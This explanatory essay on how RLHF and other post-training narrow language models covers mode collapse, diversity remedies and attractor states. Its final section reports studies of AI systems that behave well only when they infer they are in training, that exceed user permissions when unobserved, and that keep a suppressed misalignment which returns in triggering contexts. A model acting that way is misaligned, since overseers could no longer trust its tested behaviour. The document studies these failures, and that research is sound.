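| 25% (start) | 67% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 1% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 94% |

Filtering out the wrong answers would have left A's share at 67% throughout. B loses more of its share as wrong answers fall from 10% to 0.1% than it lost in the drop to 10%.

Sinha and colleagues' equation supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, even when rewards are equal. If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. A and B drift apart only while other answers earn less than they do, and the drift slows as those answers become less likely. A KL penalty changes the objective, and the best policy under the new objective keeps A and B at two to one, although Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation.

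One test of the mechanism used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The standard algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against others from the same group. The policy trained with it reached both destinations early in training but ended up going almost exclusively to the one with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus. An answer that a language model can phrase in many ways might have a similar advantage over one with only a few phrasings.

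### Giving entropy its own weight

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving variety, while Slocum and colleagues blame it for the loss. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the penalty is made of two parts:

$$-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi) \;-\; \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ penalizes it for responses that the reference model finds unlikely. Because one β controls both terms, a developer who lowers it to let the policy move further from the reference model also weakens the reward for variety.

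Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives the entropy a weight of its own, α. The best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; e^{\,r(y)/\alpha}.$$

If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, setting α to 1 makes the trained model choose A 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it, whatever β is. But the exponent $\beta/\alpha$ also flattens the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model makes a nonsensical reply a billion times less likely than a sensible one, and the reward model scores the two equally. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the trained model makes the nonsensical reply only about eight times less likely.

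| $\alpha$ | Share of A when 70% of raters prefer it | How many times less likely the nonsense is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 99.98% | 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | about 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 84% | about 63 |
| 1 | 70% | about 8 |

Nonsensical replies far outnumber sensible ones, so a developer who wants a perfectly proportional model has to rely on the reward model to reject nearly all the nonsensical ones.

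The experiments fit this trade-off. Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral 7B with DPO and with a DPO-style form of their own method, Soft Preference Learning. When asked repeatedly for a two-sentence story about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming her Dr Amelia. At a sampling temperature of 1.4, it produced new names but also fragments of computer code, while Soft Preference Learning varied the stories with much less damage. The method did at least as well as DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of a quality measure and a diversity measure. It did better than improved ways of sampling from the DPO model on six of the nine. The quality of its responses eventually fell as α rose, but they never became mostly nonsense.

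In mathematics, the benefit of Soft Preference Learning depended on difficulty. On easy and medium problems, standard DPO did best, and raising α made a single attempt less likely to succeed. On the hardest school problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. It also restored the calibration that DPO had damaged, at similar accuracy. Developers have good reason to use it if they plan to sample many times and can check the results, but less reason if they are building a chatbot that answers once.

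This remedy addresses the exaggeration of majorities. It would also soften typicality bias, because flattening the reference model's probabilities counteracts the extra power that the bias gives them. It doesn't help when the network can't represent the target.

### Rewards for unusual answers

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its answer appears in the current group of samples, to offset the advantage of common answers. This cancels the probability that multiplied each update, and the policy settles on giving answers in proportion to their rewards. They tested it on puzzles with a known set of valid answers and measured the share of that set the trained model could produce.

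| Task | GRPO | GRPO with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | 16% | 44% |
| 3D reconstruction | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs for genetic data | 10% | 61% |

These are large gains, but they come from tasks where a program can tell when two answers are the same. Free text seldom repeats exactly, so a developer would first have to decide which responses count as one answer. The causal-inference result also ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the limit on the correction. The method doesn't work with PPO and a learned value estimate, a standard setup for RLHF.

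A more basic problem is that a target proportional to reward makes little sense for a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would make the target almost uniform. Even with a meaningful zero, many mediocre answers can together outweigh an excellent one. If one excellent answer scores 1 and a hundred mediocre ones score 0.1 each, the policy gives the excellent answer only 9% of the time.

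Other methods reward difference directly. DivPO applies DPO to pairs in which the preferred response is rare and high-quality and the rejected one is common and low-quality, which should counteract typicality bias in the data. DARLING uses reinforcement learning with a reward that multiplies a quality score by a diversity score. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, in which a model answers each prompt six times under six numbered roles ("You are role 1"). Each answer earns a bonus for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five, but only if a reward model scores it above a threshold for that prompt. The paper compares the methods on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off.

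| Method | Average diversity in ideas and creative writing | Average accuracy on seven standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.16 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, same training prompts as MoDA | 0.31 | 57.9% |
| DARLING, its original recipe | 0.23 | 62.7% |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.42 | 73.2% |

These results, in which MoDA has no apparent drawback, may overstate its benefits. MoDA was rewarded in training for the distance between embeddings, which is also how diversity is measured here. On a separate measure, which estimates whether responses differ in what they imply, the average rose only from 0.43 to 0.48. Most of the gain in accuracy came from tests on which the original model did surprisingly badly, such as TruthfulQA, where it had scored 22%. With reasoning switched on, MoDA made responses about four times as diverse, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90%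 to 84% and quality on a creative benchmark fell from 4.9 to 3.4.

The original model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it was prompted for a well-received book that often appears in lists of the best. MoDA's six roles did better, producing six different books, but four of the titles contained the word "night". One of these, *The Night Fire*, is a crime novel that fits the request less well.

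The quality threshold matters a good deal. When the researchers rewarded diversity alone, the model became the most varied version they tested, but its accuracy collapsed when it answered in its numbered roles. Rewarding a weighted sum of quality and diversity had a similar effect when the weight on diversity was high, and raised diversity only modestly when the weight was low.

### Asking for several answers

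Prompting can make a model's answers more varied without changing its weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This can work because a typical list of jokes contains different jokes, so a model that keeps giving the same joke when asked for one may still be able to write a varied list.

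Asking the model for probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many. After 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 89% of the possibilities with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt and 92% with the plain request. GPT-4o covered 78% with Verbalized Sampling and 93% with the plain request. Moving the request for probabilities out of the system prompt closed much of the gap for GPT-4o and made Verbalized Sampling slightly better than the plain request for Llama. Questions like these are naturally answered with lists, so the results may not apply to stories or essays.

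Another prompting method, String Seed of Thought, has the model use a random string as a source of variation while it reasons. In the *Forty Shades of Blue* tests, it raised average diversity from 0.17 to 0.23 and left average accuracy about the same. But instruction-following accuracy fell from 80% to 62%, and quality on the creative benchmark fell from 4.9 to 0.5. These losses are less serious than they would be in training, because a prompt is easy to try and to abandon. However, prompting relies on variety that the model still has, and Dierking and colleagues showed that one-sided training can eventually make a model unresponsive to requests for a different answer.

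### Conditioning on ratings

A developer can also avoid reinforcement learning altogether. The developer labels each response with its rating, trains the model to predict responses from their labels, and then asks for a response with a high rating. The target is

$$\pi(y \mid \text{high}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; P(\text{high} \mid y).$$

If raters approve of A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the reference model gives them equal probability, the model will write A 70% of the time. This matches RLHF with a β of 1. Equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model, and the majority's view isn't exaggerated as it would be with a small β. However, B still makes up 30% of the output, even though most raters disapprove of it.

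In a forum exchange about this idea, an advocate argued that RLHF pushes a model to eliminate variation that matters to the reward, whereas conditioning still pushes it to produce something like the training data. An opponent replied that text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated outputs, collapsed anyway. Both could be right if OpenAI repeated the selection. If a developer fine-tunes a model on its approved outputs, samples from the result and selects again, the odds in favour of A after $k$ rounds are $(7/3)^k$. Ten rounds would narrow the model exactly as much as RLHF with a β of 0.1. OpenAI released few details of how it trained text-davinci-002, so this is only a guess about that model.

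Imitation doesn't have to narrow what a model says. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning could leave a model less or more diverse than its examples, depending on the model and dataset, and that it could bring diversity closer to the target whether it started too low or too high. This is consistent with Olmo 3, where broader examples restored some of the variety that narrow ones had removed. But the developer needs good examples as varied as the answers the model should give, and these are hard to write.

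## Attractors: when different beginnings lead to the same text

An attractor is a phrase, topic or ending that generated text returns to even after someone changes the text before it. The word comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so the bottom is an attractor. Attractors differ from mode collapse, which concerns how much a model's answers to one prompt vary. An attractor is a property of whole texts, and a model can have one without being predictable at any single step.

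Suppose a model writes a story by choosing each sentence from eight equally likely candidates. Seven continue the story and the eighth introduces a wedding. Once the wedding is introduced, all eight candidates are about it. The entropy is 3 bits at every sentence, and the model can write more than $10^{27}$ different stories of 30 sentences, but 98% of them reach a wedding. Another model has memorised a book of fairy tales and recites the rest of any tale from its first line. Its entropy is zero, but different first lines lead to different tales, so this model has no attractor.

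### Editing an answer midway

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus looked for attractors by editing an answer and letting the model continue from the edit. The model was text-davinci-002, which, it later turned out, OpenAI had not trained with RLHF. The prompt was a variant of "Are bugs real?", and the temperature was 0, so the model always produced the most likely next token. The original answer ended by leaving it up to each individual to decide whether bugs are real.

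janus first changed a word or two near the beginning. The model worked the change into the sentence and then closed with almost the same thought. Next, janus made the second sentence claim that people who think bugs are real naively mistake shadows for substance. The model's final sentence was identical to the original one, word for word. After several more edits, one continuation did escape and concluded that bugs are probably real. In general, the text departed from its usual course for as long as it took to make sense of the edit, then returned.

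Low entropy alone wouldn't predict that different beginnings lead to the same text. Even if a model gives each token of its usual answer a probability of 99%, we can't infer from those probabilities what it will write after a sentence it would never have produced.

Still, the original question stays in the prompt throughout, and a person might also keep their conclusion after someone changed one sentence of their essay, so a comparison with the base model is essential. janus reported finding no such attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures, but did not say how many edits that search involved.

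### The wedding parties

The best-known attractor is the wedding party, which Paul Christiano described to janus. While Christiano was at OpenAI, researchers there accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever prompt they gave it, the text ended up describing a wedding party. The transition was usually reasonable, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

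This account is second-hand, and janus introduced it as "something like this". OpenAI never published it as an experiment, so nobody outside the company knows how many stories the researchers read or how strong the KL penalty was. The researchers tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. A sentiment score isn't necessarily a model of human comparisons, so the case may not be RLHF in the strict sense.

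The exact solution of the RLHF objective does predict this kind of behaviour. Let $V$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways in which the reference model could finish a partial text. The best policy's probability for the next piece of text is then

$$\pi^*(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t})\;\frac{V(x, y_{\le t+1})}{V(x, y_{\le t})}.$$

Each possible continuation gains or loses probability according to the rewards of the endings it could lead to. The formula still applies after the text is edited, so if the same ending still has the highest reward, the policy moves towards it again.

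janus distinguished the wedding attractor, which seemed to capture every prompt, from those of text-davinci-002, which differed between unlike prompts. janus suggested that RLHF models may begin with separate attractors that merge into one as optimisation continues. This is a hypothesis that nobody has tested, but the formula shows how it could happen. Suppose that a story begins on a sinking submarine. The reference model ends it with a rescue 10% of the time, a wedding 0.002% of the time, and otherwise something sadder. The reward is 0.8 for a rescue, 1 for a wedding and 0 for anything else. (These numbers are invented.)

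| $\beta$ | Stories ending in a rescue | Stories ending in a wedding |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 0.002% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 19% | 81% |
| 0.01 | 0.001% | over 99.9% |

At a β of 0.1, submarine stories end in rescues and bakery stories would have a different happy ending, but at 0.01 they all end in weddings. Real training might never produce the weddings, because it relies on samples and the SFT model would write a wedding in only one of every 50,000 submarine stories.

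The section break has a similar explanation. Suppose that the reference model starts a new section 0.1% of the time, and that a wedding follows in 1 in 100 new sections but only 1 in 100,000 continuations of the submarine story. About half of the reference model's weddings then come after a section break. A policy that writes only weddings will keep that proportion, so it will start a new section about half the time. janus saw the break as a possible instance of power-seeking, because it frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text, and predicted that it would become more common with more optimisation. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate.

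An ending can be an attractor for all prompts only if the reward ranks it first for every prompt. A sentiment score does this because it doesn't depend on the prompt. An ordinary RLHF reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it could give a low score to a wedding scene that follows a prompt about a sinking submarine.

Training on human comparisons can still produce sameness. The over-optimised summariser that Stiennon and colleagues trained this way used one template for posts of all kinds and repeated misspellings such as "postponees". This is better evidence than the wedding story because they published the samples, although nobody edited a summary midway to see whether the template came back.

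### Phrases that recur across answers

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) looked for common structure in ordinary answers. They gave 80 short prompts to base models and to what they describe as RLHF models, and drew 100 responses to each prompt. Because base models normally produce more varied text, the researchers sampled them from only the most likely tokens making up 70% of the probability, compared with 90% for the RLHF models. With these settings, the two sets of responses contained similar numbers of different word sequences.

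Even so, the RLHF models' answers shared far more long passages. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the answers to a prompt, and a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, about a sentence. To find where the answers overlapped, Li and colleagues aligned them using software that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. The overlap was highest at the beginning and the end. Answers to a question about Python and JavaScript, for example, contained the same few phrases in the same order, with varied text in between. The researchers call these phrases anchor spans. The base model had none for the prompts they plotted.

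They argue that a model that acts has to keep its own future predictable. If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing a response, a 1,000-token response has a 37% chance of staying on track. A model that aims for a few familiar phrases can plan around them, much as a speaker relies on an outline. As evidence, they show that on their own text, the RLHF models gave their top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with below 70% for base models. On text written by people, the RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models.

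This argument explains why some predictability is useful but not why it should require fixed sentences, since a person can follow an outline without repeating the wording of an earlier talk. Li and colleagues also found that a simple statistical model could predict upcoming tokens more accurately from an RLHF model's internal state than from a base model's. This may show planning, but more predictable text is easier to anticipate even without planning.

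An attractor would produce anchor spans near the end of an answer. But the experiment doesn't show that answers would return to the same text after an edit, because they all began from the same prompt and nobody interfered with them. It also compared base models with finished ones, so it doesn't show how much of the overlap came from SFT. The narrowing made the RLHF models worse at predicting every kind of text tested, including conversations with assistants, and further training on the same kinds of text did not close the gap.

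### Loops

Some attractors arise from the task. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The text soon alternated between two forms, so each version resembled the one two steps earlier. On a scale where 1 means an exact match with that earlier version, the English results ranged from 0.60 for a large Llama 3 model to about 0.86 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

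The researchers tried to break the cycle by choosing at random among four differently worded instructions, and by switching among four models from three developers, but it persisted in both cases. They attribute it to models reinforcing their own earlier choices, and found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translating a text into another language and back. Their method encouraged such cycles by keeping the most probable of ten candidates at each round. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so the results can't show whether base models do the same.

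Literal loops, in which a model repeats itself until something stops it, are easier to trace to a stage of training. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives the share of responses that loop, averaged over six models.

| Stage | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, before its final phase | 9.8% |
| End of continued pretraining | 8.2% |
| SFT | 13.8% |
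| FTPO, a form of preference training | 1.2% |
| RLVR | 0.6% |

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a different order of training stages for a model that works at the command line. After an intermediate stage of pretraining, 61.8% of consecutive turns inside its loops repeated the previous commands exactly. After reinforcement learning, this fell to 0.3%, but the model still got stuck in loops in 11.6% of trials, using different commands from one turn to the next. A later round of SFT cut loops to below 1%.

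Models in both families looped before any preference training, and later stages removed nearly all of the looping. The K2-Horizon result also shows why counting repeated words is a poor way to measure attractors. By that measure, reinforcement learning had almost solved the problem, but the model still got stuck as often as before.

### Models talking to themselves

One striking attractor appears when two copies of a model talk to each other. Anthropic described it in May 2025 in the system card for Claude 4, a report on the models' tests and risks. Researchers connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 with minimal instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom. The conversations moved from philosophy to effusive gratitude and then to what Anthropic called "spiritual bliss", with Sanskrit, emoji, talk of cosmic unity and finally empty messages standing for silence.

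"Consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one, 54 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The system card's figure of 90–100% refers to conversations that quickly turned to consciousness and the models' own nature, though later writers often apply it to the bliss itself. Anthropic reports only that most conversations had reached spiritual themes by 30 turns.

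The same state also appeared in automated safety tests that gave Claude a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these conversations reached it within 50 turns. In one, the model went from planning a criminal network to writing short lines of Buddhist terms. But when two instances could end their conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually with thanks and without the spiritual stage. The attractor may therefore depend on forcing a conversation to continue after there is nothing left to say.

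Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) explains the pattern as a slight bias that grows because each message responds to the last. If every turn has the same chance of tipping a conversation into spiritual language, and no conversation tips back, even a 2.3% chance would tip half of all conversations within 30 turns, and a 0.28% chance would tip 13% within 50. Someone who asks Claude a single question would hardly ever notice a bias of either size. This explains how the bias grows but not where it comes from, which could be pretraining text, SFT examples or preference training. Anthropic says only that the behaviour emerged without intentional training for it.

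The destination varies between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outsider's summary of a later Anthropic test, gives consciousness as the main topic of about 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations with itself. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most common topic was whether its own talk was a performance, at about 46%. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran five conversations of 60 messages for each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all settled into the bliss state within the first half. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. So the state isn't peculiar to Anthropic, and not every Anthropic model reaches it. (The judge that classified the conversations was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test.)

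In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) staged 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. They converted each message to an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic. When a model debated itself, the conversations began in a region shared by all models and then moved to a region specific to that model. This also happened when the speakers had no side to argue. When the researchers repeated selected debates with different random seeds, the conversations ended in similar places.

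Ko and Geiping's headline statistic is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own final messages, and they take a value above one as a sign of separation. But the ratio is practically always above one, because that squared distance is the sum of the two models' spreads and the squared distance between the models' averages. Two models with the same distribution of final messages would score 2, and half of the eight models in the results scored less than that.

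When different models debated each other, some had more influence than others. Claude Haiku drew other models towards its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

*models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 forum post from a research training programme, describes the closest thing to an edit test in this setting. Two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to drift into designing procedures and systems, even when they started with climbing. The researcher then used a prompt that banned frameworks, versions and decision trees. The conversation began naturally, but by turn 22 the models had built a branching decision procedure. Adding an instruction to discuss climbing kept them on the subject, though they discussed it like engineers diagnosing a fault.

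### Whether any of this isolates RLHF

The same post contains the only comparison of attractors across training stages. The researcher ran five conversations with each of several checkpoints of OLMo, the open model family that includes Olmo 3. In the Instruct line, the results were worst late in SFT, when every conversation got stuck with both sides repeating the same courtesy in turn. DPO broke this loop, and the conversations became programming tutorials and fantasy stories. Early in reinforcement learning, the conversations covered physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300 four of the five had become sparse exchanges about being present.

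A spiritual attractor seems to grow here under reinforcement learning, but Karouzos and colleagues describe that stage of Olmo 3's training as using verifiable rewards, so it wouldn't count as RLHF. Five conversations per checkpoint is also very few, and the researcher concluded that the finished OLMo models have no single attractor of their own. Other results were questioned too. A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* noticed that the Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts seemed to come from a different system prompt than the one stated.

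The post also mentions a theory in which RLHF is almost irrelevant to attractors. A conversation between two assistants is unlike anything in post-training, so the models may lose their trained behaviour and become repetitive, like a base model. On this view, attractors show where post-training stops working. The exact solution implies the opposite, that stronger optimisation should make attractors stronger. The other conversation studies can't show which is right, because none of them had base models talking to each other. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did compare a base Llama model with its post-trained version, but they used a questionnaire and a safety test rather than conversations.

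### Whether attractors are only repetition

In his *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, Segerie was unsure whether the wedding story mattered. The attractors he knew of seemed to him "just emanations of repetition or diversity problems". To change his mind, he would need to see an inherently bad attractor that reinforcement learning had strengthened.

He was partly right. An attractor is a loss of diversity, since texts that should differ end up alike, but researchers usually measure a different loss, the one among answers to a single prompt. An attractor also differs from literal repetition, because training that removed repeated commands didn't stop K2-Horizon from going round in circles.

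In practice, an attractor limits what a user can change by intervening. Someone who dislikes a repetitive model's answer can rewrite the middle and continue from there, but with a strong attractor, the model will still write the ending the user was trying to avoid. An agent that drifts back to its old plan after being corrected would be a more serious case, though none of these studies demonstrates it.

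Nobody has produced the example that Segerie asked for. The bliss state interrupted harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that models answered dangerous questions safely more often after their conversations, particularly after those that ended in bliss. Bliss may not be the cause, because the conversations that reached it came largely from different models than those that didn't, and a conversation about arithmetic also helped one model. An assistant that abandons its task for meditation in 13% of long tests is unreliable even if the meditation is harmless. However, Anthropic did not report whether reinforcement learning had made this more likely.

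### An experiment that could settle the cause

A decisive experiment would apply the same edits to base, SFT and RLHF versions of one model. Nobody has run it. The Olmo 3 developers released suitable base and SFT checkpoints, but the RLHF versions would have to be trained from that SFT model against a reward model fitted to human comparisons, with β set to, say, 1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. Each setting would need several runs, since an attractor might appear in a single run by chance.

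The researchers would collect a few hundred partial stories and answers, some written by people and some by each model. They would need both because Li and colleagues found that RLHF models are far more confident when continuing their own text. The researchers would then make two edited versions of each partial text, one with a trivial change, such as a different name, and one with a change that should lead to a different ending, such as the death of the character who was about to marry. Every model would continue the original and both edited versions many times.

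People who don't know which model wrote what would then judge whether pairs of endings are essentially the same. Three rates of matching would separate the possibilities. (The percentages are invented, and the middle column refers to the second kind of edit.)

| What the model has | Two endings of the same unedited text match | An unedited and an edited ending match | Endings of unrelated texts match |
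|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of variety | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Low variety but no attractor | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| A separate attractor for each prompt | 90% | 85% | 2% |
| One attractor for all prompts | 90% | 90% | 88% |

People should also finish some of the edited texts themselves, because certain endings may survive an edit for good reasons.

To test whether low entropy alone explains the attractor, the researchers would lower the temperature of the base and SFT models until their average entropy per token matched that of each RLHF model. Raising the RLHF model's temperature instead would fill its text with nonsense. If matching the entropy removed the differences in the middle column, low entropy would be enough to explain the attractor. The first column would still need checking, because models with equal entropy per token can differ in how varied their whole texts are.

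If RLHF creates attractors, the RLHF models should return to their usual endings more often than the SFT model at the same entropy, and more often still as β falls. Under janus's hypothesis, the middle column should also rise first, and the last column should rise only at the smallest values of β. If the SFT model already returns as often as all the RLHF versions, the SFT examples are the more likely cause, and a new reward model wouldn't help.

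Repeating the experiment with a second reward model, fitted to different raters' choices, would show whether the endings the model returns to change with the reward, as they should if the reward creates them. Segerie also claimed that a model trained by reinforcement learning shouldn't be more directed than rejection sampling, which here means best-of-N from the SFT model. This could be tested by choosing the best of N continuations after each edit, with N set to give a similar KL divergence. If best-of-N returned to the same endings just as often, the reward would be at fault, not the reinforcement learning.

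## What good behaviour in training does not guarantee elsewhere

Most of the faults described so far appear on prompts like those used in training, so a careful developer can find them before release. A harder problem is a model that does what raters want in training but something else in a situation nobody rated. The argument behind this concern applies to any method that trains on examples, though critics often present it as a fault of RLHF.

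### Two assistants with the same reward

Suppose a developer trains a travel-booking assistant, which should ask before spending the user's money. In every rated conversation, the user is there to answer. A policy that asks before every purchase receives the same reward as one that asks only when the user is there and otherwise buys whatever fits the request, because the two respond identically to every rated prompt.

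The KL penalty doesn't distinguish them either because, like the reward, it is computed only on the policy's responses to training prompts. In this sense, feedback underdetermines the policy. What the assistant does while the user is asleep doesn't affect the objective, and more ratings of ordinary conversations wouldn't change that, even if every rating were correct.

Some situations could appear among the training prompts but are too rare to matter. One that arises once in 100,000 prompts has a 73% chance of never appearing among the 31,000 that Ouyang and colleagues used, yet a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would meet it about 1,000 times daily. (Both rates are invented.)

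The assistant will still do something when the user is away. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple case in which a model is a mixture of fixed policies and training adjusts only their weights. Policies that earn less than the best available reward gradually lose their weight. If two policies tie for the best, the one that starts with more weight keeps extending its lead, much as common answers did over rare ones in Sinha and colleagues' analysis. So if pretraining and SFT have made "buy when the user is away" slightly more likely than "always ask", reinforcement learning that never tests the difference could widen the gap. A real network's policies also change during training, so the analysis suggests a tendency but does not predict the outcome.

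*The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies similar reasoning to motives. It argues that training should favour whatever motives produce the behaviour that gets them selected. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that different motives can produce nearly identical behaviour in training but lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out what happens when an AI system reflects on its own motives.

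There are three possible explanations for an assistant that buys tickets at night without asking, and critics often fail to distinguish them. It may have learned the wrong goal, such as completing bookings. It may have bought without asking before RLHF, which suppressed the habit only in conversation. Or it may ask only when it infers that it is in training.

### Learning the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation means an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Brown and Young (2026) measured it in small mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object such as a red cross, and nothing in this training shows whether the colour or the shape matters.

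Researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, producing another 96 agents. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps. They then put every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 276 pairs, including some with colours and shapes the agent had never encountered, and ran 100 attempts at each.

The agents' preferences were orderly, even though no reward covered these choices and the agents could have wandered about or simply chased their latest goal. Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted choices from differences in score, using the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

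Shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences substantially. A developer who examines only the last stage of training may miss where a preference came from.

The agents were image-processing networks in an 8-by-8 maze, and earlier research had found that such networks tend to favour shape. A language model will have different biases. But the experiment shows that an agent can pursue a definite goal that nobody chose when it is outside its training conditions.

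*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes to concentrate training on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. Such situations, like a maze with a red ring and a blue cross, tend to separate the intended goal from a shortcut. Choosing the situations with the lowest reward works less well, because in some of them no agent could earn much. For the travel assistant, the developer would add conversations in which the user has gone to bed, but someone must first think of that case or build a simulator that can produce it.

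### Suppressing a behaviour without removing it

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in many other ways. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three ways of preventing or repairing it. The first is to mix harmless examples into the bad ones, and the second is to fine-tune the model afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless examples. The third, inoculation prompting, changes the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model won't learn to do it unasked.

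All three treatments could appear to succeed on standard tests. But the models became misaligned again when the context resembled the original bad examples or, after inoculation, the inoculation prompt. In those contexts they misbehaved as broadly as untreated models. The treatments did lower the overall rate of bad behaviour, but a developer who tested only with generic prompts would greatly overestimate their effect.

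None of these treatments was RLHF. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) tested whether RLHF on chat prompts carried over to agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to get something done. The travel assistant needs the same kind of test, with ratings from conversations and a trial in which it can spend money.

Further training is another way to look for suppressed behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that aligned models tended to return to the behaviour they had learned in pretraining when fine-tuned again. They call this elasticity and report that it increases with model size and the amount of pretraining data. They explain it by treating training as data compression. Because pretraining uses far more data than alignment, a little further fine-tuning should damage the alignment much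 more than it damages what the model learned in pretraining, possibly by orders of magnitude.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) highlights another of Ji and colleagues' findings. Models trained on more aligned examples did better at first but got worse faster when fine-tuned on bad ones. In the theory, the cause is a restoring force that grows with distance from the pretrained state.

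A faster decline in good behaviour is weak evidence that a force pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. Suppose one model behaves well 90% of the time and another 70%, and that every thousand bad examples in further training halve each model's distance from 50%. The first thousand examples lower the better model's rate by 20 points and the other's by 10, although both follow the same rule. The tendency to return to pretrained behaviour is better evidence that alignment training had left that behaviour easy to recover.

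### Behaving well because it is training

A model that can tell training from ordinary use could behave well only in training, though having this ability doesn't mean it will act on it. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial tests from real use, and their own experiment shows how training would affect a model that acted on the difference.

The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 answers to multiple-choice science questions, each labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The answers were written as two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded correct answers.

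| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as Alice | about 50% | almost 100% |
| Accuracy under label A | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy under label B | 40% | 0% |

The questions were the same under both labels, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The pattern also appeared in models from other developers and in one with 27 billion parameters. Someone monitoring only the training tasks would have seen steady improvement while the model became useless on the same questions under the other label.

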